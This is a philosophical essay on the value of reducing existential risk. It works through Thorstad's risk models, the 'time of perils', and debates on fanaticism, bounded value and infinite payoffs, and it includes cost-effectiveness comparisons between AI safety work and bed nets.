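People who want to reduce existential risk often stress how high it is. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and experts at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave extinction by that date a median probability of 19%. David Thorstad, a philosopher who also worked at the Global Priorities Institute, argued that such pessimism usually weakens the case for preventing catastrophe. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a model of Ord's in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

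v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4v. At 0.1%, it is 999v.

Suppose that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the future, or v/r in total. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which does not depend on r.

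If r is 20% and f is 10%, the action cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. Survival is worth 5v, so the expected value of the future rises from 0.80 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same proportional cut lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. The gains are equal because a higher r makes the absolute cut in risk larger but the expected future after survival proportionally shorter.

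Even eliminating this century's risk completely would add no more than v. That is still a lot by ordinary standards. With ten billion lives per century, a 10% cut in the risk is worth a billion lives, which would cost $4 trillion to save with bed nets. But tiny reductions are worth almost nothing. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a trillionth of its size is worth a hundredth of a life. With Bostrom's Earth-only total of 10¹⁶ lives, the same cut would be worth 2,000 lives.

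The higher the starting risk, the less a cut of one percentage point is worth. Lowering the risk from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v, while lowering it from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v.

Thorstad then tried to make the model more favourable to longtermists by allowing that later centuries might be worth more than this one, because populations may grow and people may live better. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the value of a century stays constant or grows linearly, quadratically or cubically over time. A civilisation that settled space in all directions at a fixed speed would achieve roughly cubic growth.

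| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes safety more valuable at every level of risk, but it also means that assuming a higher risk reduces that value by a larger factor. With cubic growth, a 10% cut in risk is worth over a million times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. Thorstad doubted that such growth would start soon enough to matter much to a civilisation in great danger.

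Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2%, is worth 45v. Only complete and permanent safety has unlimited value in this model, and Thorstad knew of no proposal that could achieve it.

### A time of perils

Longtermists can escape this result if the risk is high now but will soon fall. Sagan, who had counted the lost generations of a nuclear war in 1983, later wrote of a "time of perils" through which every technological civilisation must pass. Thorstad modelled it as N dangerous centuries at a risk of r, followed by a much lower risk of q per century for ever after. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

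fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q)/q

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than v. In the second term, fr is the chance that the action prevents extinction this century, (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and the last factor is the value of the safe future. The results below assume a present risk (r) of 20% and a relative cut (f) of 10%.

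| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(Thorstad's discussion of the table misprints 16 as 160.) The value of reducing risk is large only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. Someone who has a 20% daily chance of dying this weekend, but can expect a long life if she survives, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If the same danger lasts all year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

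A time of perils also changes what pessimism implies. If the risk is r per century and the danger lasts N centuries, the value of a given proportional cut depends on r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which is greatest when r = 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, the value therefore keeps rising until the risk reaches about 50% per century. If only this century is dangerous, the value is almost proportional to the risk. Pessimists who expect the danger to be brief are therefore right to find it urgent, and Thorstad's paradox applies to people who expect it to last.

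Thorstad considered three reasons to expect a fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad objected that even perfect unity would have a limited effect. Some countries already contain over 5% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as such a country does now. That might make safety 20 times as important to decision-makers, but a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. The comparison is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how much extra concern it takes to lower the risk by a given amount.

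The second reason comes from a model of economic growth by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), in which risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β. C is what society produces for consumption, H is what it produces for safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. As people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so the best policy moves workers into safety work. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero.

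Thorstad thought this was among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he had two main doubts. First, consumption drives the risk in the model, while pessimists mostly fear new technology, and safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Second, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society allocates its resources in the best way, but a country that pays for safety bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Pessimists complain that the world spends far too little on safety, so they can hardly assume that governments will overcome this problem.

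Sagan, Ćirković and Elon Musk have all offered the third reason, that a civilisation on several planets can survive the loss of one. Settling other planets would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over a century at 1 in 10,000, a tiny part of the one in six he gives for all existential risks. Thorstad thought that an AI able to control the whole Earth, or terrorists able to infect everyone on it, would probably also reach a colony on Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safe, but they are many thousands of years away.

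He left out a fourth reason, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single power able to manage every risk. For anyone who expects such AI within decades, this is probably the main reason to think the period will be short. MacAskill and Assadi's argument for lock-in makes it more plausible, since a system that could enforce a constitution for ever could also enforce a ban on engineered viruses. Such a system could also make a bad society permanent.

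Longtermists do not need to be confident about any of this. Suppose the perils last two centuries and the risk afterwards is one in ten million per century, low enough for humanity to expect about a billion more years. A 10% cut in today's risk is then worth 160,000v. Someone who gave this scenario a 1% chance, and otherwise expected a 20% risk per century for ever, would still value the cut at 1,600v. The scenario would add less than the simple model's 0.1v only if she gave it a chance below about one in 1.6 million. Thorstad's arguments give good reason to doubt a time of perils, but they are not strong enough to justify a probability that low. However, a longtermist who relied on a chance of one in a million would again face the problem of Pascal's mugging.

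### Three alleged mistakes

In his 2023 working paper on the moral mathematics of existential risk, Thorstad turned from general models to specific published estimates and argued that they contain three errors.

The first mistake is to confuse the cumulative risk over the whole future with the risk in one period. Bostrom valued a one in 10⁸ reduction in risk at 10⁸ lives by assuming a billion-year future on Earth. Thorstad calculated that for humanity to have even a one in 10⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be about 1.6 in a million (the exact figure is nearer 1.8). That is about 100,000 times lower than a risk of 15% or 20%. A reduction that looks tiny over a billion years may therefore require an enormous improvement in every century, most of it outside our control. If one generation runs a one in ten risk, the next 100,000 or so would have to run none to bring the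 average down to one in a million.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents Bostrom's reduction as obviously easy. But the first mistake is a mistake only if there is no time of perils. If later centuries will be almost perfectly safe, cutting this century's risk by one in 10⁸ cuts the cumulative risk by nearly as much, and Bostrom's multiplication is correct.

The second alleged error is to ignore background risk, meaning the other dangers that could still end humanity after one has been reduced. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017) had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last another million years. Thorstad recalculated their results with other risks included, first for a permanent cut and then for a cut in this century alone. The table uses one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's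 three estimates of the pandemic risk, a probability of between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 7,000 per century.

| Total risk per century | How long the cut lasts | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Not included (original estimate) | | $18 to $50 |
| 1% | For ever | $18 to $50 |
| 20% | For ever | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| 1% | This century | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20% | This century | $35,000 to $100,000 |

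Thorstad used a figure of about $100 per year of life for the best global health charities. If the total risk is 20%, pandemic work costs far more than that per year of life in either case.

Much of this comes from combining a high total risk with a very low risk of pandemics. In the last row, pandemics make up less than a thousandth of the total risk, so preventing them achieves little. When the cut covers only this century, the cost per year of life is $25 divided by pandemics' share of the total risk. If pandemics made up a quarter of a 20% risk, the cost would be $100, the same as for the health charities. Thorstad's correction to the method is right, but the result depends on which danger someone works on and that danger's share of the total risk.

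The third alleged error is to count how many people a planet or galaxy could hold instead of how many it probably will. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from over five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below the replacement level of about two for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction, compared with the 5 × 10¹⁶ suggested in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

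Thorstad applied the same idea to space. If settlers need a thousand years to fill a new planet before moving on, and stars are about five light years apart, civilisation spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%. Then, in Tarsney's model, the highest risk at which preventing extinction beats the certain benefit falls from 1.34% to 0.145% per century.

Demographers can usefully project the next century or two, but a projection that covers the rest of history assumes that no later culture, technology or government will ever raise birth rates. Thorstad argues that groups with many children are unlikely to reverse the decline, because their birth rates are falling too, and that labour-saving technology has not reversed it so far. These are good reasons to think a small population is likely, but much weaker reasons to think the expected number of future births is small. If there were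 a 99% chance of 30 billion more births and a 1% chance of Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴, the expected number would still be about 10¹². Thorstad himself points out that digital people designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space than humans would.

Falling populations might also change which disasters matter most. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) includes a chapter by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models*. Thorstad, citing an earlier version, explains that a war or famine could reduce the number of future people by between a hundredth and a tenth as much as extinction would. If birth rates do not respond to population size, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would also prevent about a tenth of all later births. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people would likewise prevent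 99% of later births, and killing the last 1% would add little to the loss. His contrary judgement depends on the survivors' descendants eventually repopulating the Earth.

These corrections have very different effects on Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. With ten billion lives per century and a constant risk of 20%, Thorstad calculates that a future on Earth holds about 4 × 10¹⁰ expected lives instead of 10¹⁴. Work on asteroids and pandemics is then at least thousands of times less cost-effective than bed nets. AI work is still slightly more cost-effective, since it needs only 2.5 × 10¹⁰ future lives to match bed nets. Under Geruso and Spears's projection, AI work and bed nets are roughly equal.

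But someone who thinks the total risk is 20% will probably put the risk from AI above 0.1%. If the AI risk were 10%, and $1 billion still prevented 1% of it, each $100 would save about four future lives, 160 times as many as bed nets. It would also save 0.8 lives among the eight billion people alive today. Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to present people alone. That would be an excellent reason to fund the work, but a weak argument for strong longtermism, which requires the far-future benefits to be much larger than the near-future ones.

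Greaves and MacAskill's estimates also apply only to the next dollars spent, while few people fund this work. The first $71 million spent on asteroid detection saved over a thousand times as many expected lives per dollar as further detection would. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal form of it, but they reach no firm conclusion about whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

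## Whether the argument commits its users to fanaticism

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $4,000 given to AI safety work has about a 1 in 25 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, while the same money spent on bed nets saves a life. Someone who expects 10²⁴ future lives and maximises expected value should choose AI safety, and should still choose it if the chance were a billion times smaller. Many people think that reasoning which leads to this second conclusion must contain a mistake.

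Fanaticism is the view that any sure good is worse than a nonzero chance, however small, of some large enough good. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) connects this view with Bostrom's 2003 paper. On the more conservative of Bostrom's estimates, lowering existential risk by one in 10²⁴ would do more good than saving 100,000 people, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

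Even if expected-value reasoning is fanatical, the case for reducing existential risk may not depend on fanaticism. People who reject fanaticism could still accept the case if the real chances of helping are large enough.

Expected-value reasoning is fanatical only if value has no upper limit. A gamble with a one in a trillion chance of success beats a sure good only if its prize is worth over a trillion times as much. Total utilitarianism always allows for such a prize, since twice as many happy lives are worth twice as much. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that caution alone doesn't prevent fanaticism. In Buchak's theory of risk aversion, a cautious person with a risk-aversion parameter of k = 1.5 treats a one in a million chance as if it were one in a billion. The prize then has to be a billion times as good as the sure thing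 instead of a million times, but a large enough finite prize still exists.

### A chain of good trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with 99.9% probability. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

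If the devil is slightly less generous, the chance of winning becomes tiny after fewer trades. If each new ticket is 99% as likely to win as the one before, the chance is about 37% after 100 trades, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. Each trade seems good, yet the first ticket seems much better than the last.

Every theory has one of three implications for such a chain. The first is that one should trade all the way to the end, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second, timidity, is that one should reject a trade somewhere, because no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third is that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, which means that "better than" is not transitive.

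If we deny transitivity, every ticket is worse than some other ticket, since each is worse than the next and the last is worse than the first. We then can't use the ranking to choose which one to keep. Someone who acted on it might pay a small fee to trade each ticket for the next and another to get the first one back, ending up with the same ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour denying transitivity, but they think it reasonable to become more confident in that option after seeing the problems with the other two.

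Timid theories have odd implications even when the prize was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. On a timid theory, this may be no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. But the raffle would surely be better if a winning ticket saved 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the rest of the time. Raising the larger number to 100,000 and lowering the smaller one to 998 would surely improve it again. After a thousand such steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this last raffle is better than the first, and the timid theory is wrong about them.

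The St Petersburg gamble poses a problem for recklessness. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses, 2ⁿ happy lives are created. There is a 1/2 chance of two lives, a 1/4 chance of four, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, so the expected total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any result it can have, and whatever the result, you would rather exchange it for another try.

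Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem doesn't depend on expected-value theory. Under a reckless theory, there is always a prize so large that a half chance of it is better than some sure good, then another so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the first prize, and so on without end. If an option that turns out at least as well whatever happens is at least as good, then a single gamble over all these prizes is better than each of them.

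It may also be hard to stay timid while giving recklessness some credence. Suppose someone is 99% sure that value has a ceiling and 1% sure that it doesn't. If she combines the two views as expected utility theory would, her overall scale of value is a weighted sum of the two views' scales, which has no ceiling if one of them has none. She will therefore choose recklessly despite being almost certain that recklessness is wrong. Beckstead and Thomas allow that this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, such as by acting on the theory one finds most probable.

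### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with what people must accept if they reject it. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, a donor with £1,500 can either buy mosquito nets, which would very probably save a life, or fund computer simulations of brains, which might allow valuable lives to continue indefinitely but are probably physically impossible. A fanatic would choose the simulations if the potential gain were large enough.

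Wilkinson's best-known argument concerns events that nobody can affect. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, another galaxy may contain n happy lives whatever we do, and we choose between two plans for our own galaxy. The table shows how many lives exist in each case, where p and q are probabilities.

| Plan | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | n far away | none | none |
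| Small plan | n far away | n here | none |
| Large plan | n far away and N here | none | none |

Let N be a trillion times n, and let p be more than a trillion times q. The large plan creates a trillion times as many lives as the small one, with over a trillion times the probability, so it looks far better. But if we count the lives in both galaxies, the small plan gives n lives with probability p + q, while the large plan gives n + N lives with the slightly lower probability p. On a timid theory, there must be some case of this kind where no increase in the number of lives makes up for the slight loss of probability. The large plan is then no better than the small one, because some people might exist in a galaxy we can't influence.

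In Wilkinson's version, the distant events are in the past. Whether we should fund bed nets or a long shot might depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt. An opponent of fanaticism could avoid this by saying that known facts about the past never matter. Wilkinson replies with the case of the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know much less. If we are uncertain in the right way about how much good or bad happened there, then once we count it in the total, the long shot can be at least as likely as the safe option to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. We should then choose the long shot. But we also know that if we learned what happened there, we would judge the long shot no better than the safe option, whatever the facts were. It seems absurd not to adopt that judgement now, without waiting for years of archaeological work.

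Russell found neither argument persuasive. Beckstead and Thomas's case gets its appeal from separability, the general principle that anything far away that is the same under both options makes no difference to which is better. Russell used a St Petersburg gamble to show that this principle can't be true if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

Call the gamble W. Now toss one extra coin to settle two further gambles, X and Y, as follows.

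| Extra coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2ⁿ | 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |
| Tails | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 | 1 | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

X gives a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven. W gives one more life at each of these probabilities, so W is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, must then be better than X here and Y there. But two copies of W always give 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives, as many as X and Y together.

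A defender of the distant-galaxy argument could restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which would avoid the contradiction and still support fanaticism. Russell didn't see why anyone should believe the restricted principle if the general one is false. Beckstead and Thomas had anticipated part of this reply, writing that they could tolerate modest violations of separability but that timidity leads to dramatic ones.

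He had a similar reply to the Indus Valley argument, which assumes that one option isn't better than another if nothing you could learn would make you think it better. Fanatics also violate this principle, so the argument is a problem for both sides. Suppose a fanatic compares two independent St Petersburg gambles, one slightly more generous than the other. The more generous gamble is better beforehand. But whatever its result, the fanatic will prefer the other gamble after learning it, because the result is finite and the other gamble's expected value is still infinite.

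Russell found that sweeping versions of the principles count against fanaticism, that restricted versions count for it, and that every consistent view was very strange. He didn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replied that the premises of the Egyptology argument could be defended against objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argued that the intuitions against fanaticism, though appealing, are untenable in their full generality. Russell's reply does at least remove the impression that fanaticism is a tidier theory than its rivals.

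### Ceilings and thresholds

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value is bounded, a view that appeared earlier as a defence of Dichotomy. If no outcome can be worth more than a million times as much as a given good, a chance of less than one in a million of any outcome can never be better than getting that good for certain.

A ceiling on value creates a difficulty because differences near the ceiling become negligible even when the odds are good. Suppose ten billion more years of happy life would bring you very close to the most value that any number of years could have. A coin toss offers you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You could have 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads instead if you accepted one more second of misery on tails. The additional years might be worth less than avoiding that second, in which case you would have to refuse the trade.

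A ceiling on value doesn't even rule out every strange long shot. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that the past was wonderful too, but can't disprove a conspiracy theory that earlier generations invented the records to hide a miserable history. If the records are true, the world's total value is already so near the ceiling that a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing, whereas the conspiracy theory leaves plenty of room for improvement. An action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can therefore be better than one that helps everyone alive if it is false.

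Russell describes two ways to set the ceiling. If there is a single ceiling for the whole universe, known events in ancient Egypt can affect what we should do now. If each region has its own ceiling, distant events make no difference to our choices, but no amount of good in one galaxy could make up for a large enough loss in another.

Others would leave value unlimited and ignore very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed in a letter of 1714 that people should treat such probabilities as zero. In its simple form, the rule gives results that depend on how finely we describe the possible outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we listed them separately, we would ignore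 them all under the rule.

Beckstead and Thomas fix this problem by ignoring the extremes of a gamble instead of its individual outcomes. With a threshold of one in 100,000, you set aside the best results that together have less than that probability, and likewise the worst, and use them only to break ties. This works however finely you describe the outcomes, but the threshold is still sharp. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differed by only a few trillionths of a per cent. A 1.1 in 100,000 chance is also hardly less of a long shot than a 1 in 100,000 chance, yet under this rule a large enough prize can justify the first and not the second. Making the threshold vague might reduce this problem, though people would still have to decide roughly where it lies.

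Tarsney tried to find a non-arbitrary limit on fanaticism. His *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites Bostrom's sentence about a billionth of a percentage point as a Pascalian conclusion that a better theory should not require. The theory he defends uses only stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. On its own, this criterion rarely favours a gamble over a sure thing, but we are also uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains.

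Suppose that this background value could lie anywhere in a range about s lives wide, with probabilities that fall off slowly towards the extremes. Saving one life for certain adds roughly 1/s to the probability that the universe's total reaches a given level near the middle of the range. A chance p of saving N lives adds roughly pN/s, as long as N is much smaller than s. The gamble therefore does better whenever pN is greater than 1, as expected-value theory implies. But it can't add more than p to the probability of reaching any level, no matter how large N is. If p is well below 1/s, the certain option is more likely to reach some levels, and neither option dominates.

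The line between ordinary and fanatical gambles then depends on how uncertain we are about the background. In Bostrom's example, after his 1% discount, a one in 10²² chance of saving 10⁵² lives would dominate saving a billion people for sure only if s were greater than about 10³¹ lives. Anyone less uncertain than that could choose either option. Russell calls the theory's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because it doesn't forbid the fanatical choice. Tarsney's theory also makes our obligations depend on uncertainty about distant places, a dependence of the kind that troubled Wilkinson.

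### Larger universes and infinite payoffs

A fanatic has no reason to consider only the cosmic endowment. A 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ chance of securing 10¹⁰⁰⁰ lives elsewhere is worth 10¹⁰⁰ lives in expectation, which exceeds Bostrom's largest estimate for everything we can reach, 10⁵⁸ lives.

In a LessWrong post, Wei Dai suggested that the potential waste in our universe might be too small for a total utilitarian to care about. She should have been willing to trade influence here for influence in universes with far more resources, so perhaps she should now act as if she had done so. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he considered what she might do if she didn't accept this reasoning. Our universe may be a simulation running inside much richer universes. Our descendants, or a superintelligence descended from us, might escape through a flaw in the computer, a weakness in the minds of those running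 it, or their kindness. The value at stake could then be far greater than the astronomical value in our universe alone.

Dai didn't recommend trying to escape. He thought it would be easy to make a philosophical mistake and lose most of this value, with no experiment to reveal the error. He wanted civilisation to become better at philosophy first, and advanced AI to help correct its users' mistakes instead of simply deferring to them. Asked whether this was a Pascal's mugging, he said he wasn't sure, but that he was proposing to work out the right answer rather than pay the mugger. That reply is reasonable, but only up to a point. If better philosophy is worth having for its own sake or for ordinary decisions, his advice can be justified without appealing to larger universes. But a fanatic who followed it because of an extremely small chance of reaching them would already be basing the choice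 on the size of the largest possible payoff.

For a fanatic, infinite payoffs outweigh all of these. If a tiny chance of some huge finite good is better than a given sure good, the same chance of an infinite good must be better still. A fanatic who thinks infinite value is possible should therefore prefer any chance of it, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. Beckstead and Thomas show that, with one further assumption, she should also prefer a higher chance of infinite value to a lower one, whatever finite goods she gives up. Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives could then matter only when she is choosing between options with the same chance of infinite value.

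Fanaticism about infinite value might not change a person's practical advice much. A flourishing, long-lasting civilisation would probably be better placed to find a way to infinite value, if there is one, so preventing extinction could still be the best policy. But the reasons would be odd. For a fanatic, the main benefit of avoiding lung cancer would be a greater chance of living until somebody discovers how to make life infinitely good. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a future civilisation that is almost certain, and right, that infinite value is impossible. It could build a utopia, but fanatics would spend nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs as long as any doubt remained.

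Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, raises a similar worry about the longtermist movement. Ajeya Cotra had compared following a philosophical argument to ever stranger conclusions with riding a "train to crazy town". Some people get off before the astronomical waste argument, but those who stay on may face further stops. Carlsmith argues that infinite ethics draws attention away from finite effects, even astronomical ones, and that existing theories break down in places. This is a serious problem for anyone who accepted Bostrom's conclusion on the principle that one should always give priority to the larger number. Someone who accepted it because humanity faces a sizeable danger has less reason to continue to the stranger conclusions.

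*Problems for Impartiality* (Russell, 2022) gives an example of such a breakdown. Hazardous matter threatens two planets and will decay at an unknown time. If people leave it alone, there is a 1/3 chance that one generation suffers on both planets, a 2/9 chance that the next two generations do, a 4/27 chance that the next four do, and so on. If they bury it, the decay comes later and lasts twice as long, but harms only one planet, picked at random.

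In every case, the same number of people suffer whether or not they bury it, so burying it seems pointless, but it lowers every person's risk. The risk falls from 1/3 to zero for the first generation, from 2/9 to 1/6 for the next two, and from 4/27 to 1/9 for the next four. If we care equally about everyone wherever and whenever they live, we have to give up either the rule that an option sure to turn out just as well is just as good, or the rule that whatever improves everyone's prospects is better. Utilitarians usually accept both. Russell says that some of these problems also arise when the future is finite but of unknown length, so they are not just puzzles about infinity.

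### One donation, a whole field and the danger itself

Whether work on existential risk is a long shot depends on which probability we look at. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimates and adds a row for someone who thinks the risk from AI is 10% and that the work would still prevent a hundredth of it. The last column assumes each dollar has the same effect.

| Work and its total cost | Chance of the catastrophe within a century | Reduction from the whole programme | Reduction from $4,000 |
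|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids, $1.2 billion | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 90 quadrillion |
| Preparing for pandemics, $250 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 140 trillion |
| AI safety, $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25 billion |
| AI safety if the risk is 10%, $1 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 million |

One donor's effect is tiny in every row. If "ignore small probabilities" means ignoring any small chance of making a difference, no ordinary donor has a reason to give to any of this work. But the rule that Beckstead and Thomas constructed doesn't have this result, because it ignores extreme outcomes only if they are themselves improbable. If humanity has, say, a 90% chance of a long future, that future is likely with or without the donation, so the rule counts a tiny increase in its probability in full. The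 rule ignores a mugger's promise because the outcome he describes is almost impossible whatever you do. It would also ignore futures with 10⁵⁸ lives if their total probability were below the threshold.

Petra Kosonen, in a paper published by the Global Priorities Institute, argues that the far future can remain important even if we discount small probabilities. People who discount their own chance of making a difference have a further problem. Funding a $1 billion programme with gifts of $4,000 takes 250,000 donors. If each donor dismissed her own contribution as negligible, the programme would fail even if they all thought it worth the money.

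The usual comparison with voting relies on this point. A voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election that affects 300 million people does as much expected good by voting as she would by giving 30 of them the same benefit for certain. The calculation doesn't need to include future generations, and her side is sure to win if enough of its voters turn out.

The 250,000 donors are in a weaker position. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, they have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe between them, or 1 in 1,000 if the risk from AI is 10%. On Yudkowsky's illustrative figure of $10 billion for ten percentage points, 2.5 million such donors would have a one in ten chance, which is closer to an election. The analogy fails completely for the remaining asteroids, where everyone's contributions together reduce the risk by one in 300 billion. Yudkowsky distinguished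 such gifts from Pascal's wager by calling each one a small part of a large effort, but this helps only if the large effort is likely enough to make a difference.

Someone who thinks value is bounded can also favour some of this work. Suppose that no future can be worth more than a trillion lives, and that surviving would bring us close to that limit. The $1 billion AI programme would then be worth about ten million lives, while spending the money on bed nets would save 250,000. Pandemic preparation would be worth about 450,000 lives, but spending the same $250 billion on nets would save over 60 million at today's price. The asteroid search would be worth about three lives, compared with 300,000 for nets. A limit of a trillion lives is far from fanatical, and it favours AI safety even on Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of the danger.

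Thorstad points out that the objection to long-odds gambles is stronger if the stakes are also lower than longtermists assume. On his figure of 4 × 10¹⁰ expected future lives, the $4,000 donation to AI safety is worth only 1.6 lives, so even a slight reluctance to gamble would favour bed nets. But if the risk from AI were 10%, the donation would still be worth far more than the nets.

The claim that any reduction in existential risk, however small, outweighs every other good cause requires something close to fanaticism. Without fanaticism, the smallest reduction that would still take priority depends on how willing one is to act on small probabilities of large benefits, and on how valuable the future could be. Funding AI safety on the figures above does not require so strong a claim, but it does require evidence that $1 billion would prevent about a hundredth of the danger, and assuming a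 larger future does not remove the need for that evidence.

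## Whether the stakes override other moral duties

Someone can believe that reducing existential risk does more good than anything else and still deny that anyone has a duty to do it, or accept the duty but deny that it justifies harming or abandoning people alive today. Writers on astronomical stakes often treat these three claims as one. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, for example, presents longtermism as the view that one's "highest ethical duty" is to improve the odds of humanity's survival and spread through space, "however slightly".

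Bostrom's arithmetic is relevant only to which actions do the most good. Concluding that we have a duty to take those actions requires a premise about what morality demands, and justifying harm requires a further premise about rights.

### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Greaves and MacAskill try to supply the premise about duty without assuming that people must always do what is best. They rely on two common ideas. A side-constraint is a limit on what anyone may do even for the sake of a better outcome, such as a ban on torture. A personal prerogative is a permission to favour one's own life, family or projects over the greater good. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

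1. If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and only fairly minor prerogatives are involved, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option close to the best.

According to strong longtermism, options close to the best overall are also close to the best for the far future, so people ought to choose them.

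Premise 1 is modest in that it leaves room for absolute prohibitions, and for absolute permissions such as saving one's own child. Greaves and MacAskill support it by pointing out that most people reject Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, because that view ignores the stakes. They also cite wartime, when people may lose the usual freedom to buy luxuries, live with their families or avoid danger. They note that the premise closely resembles the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 principle that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

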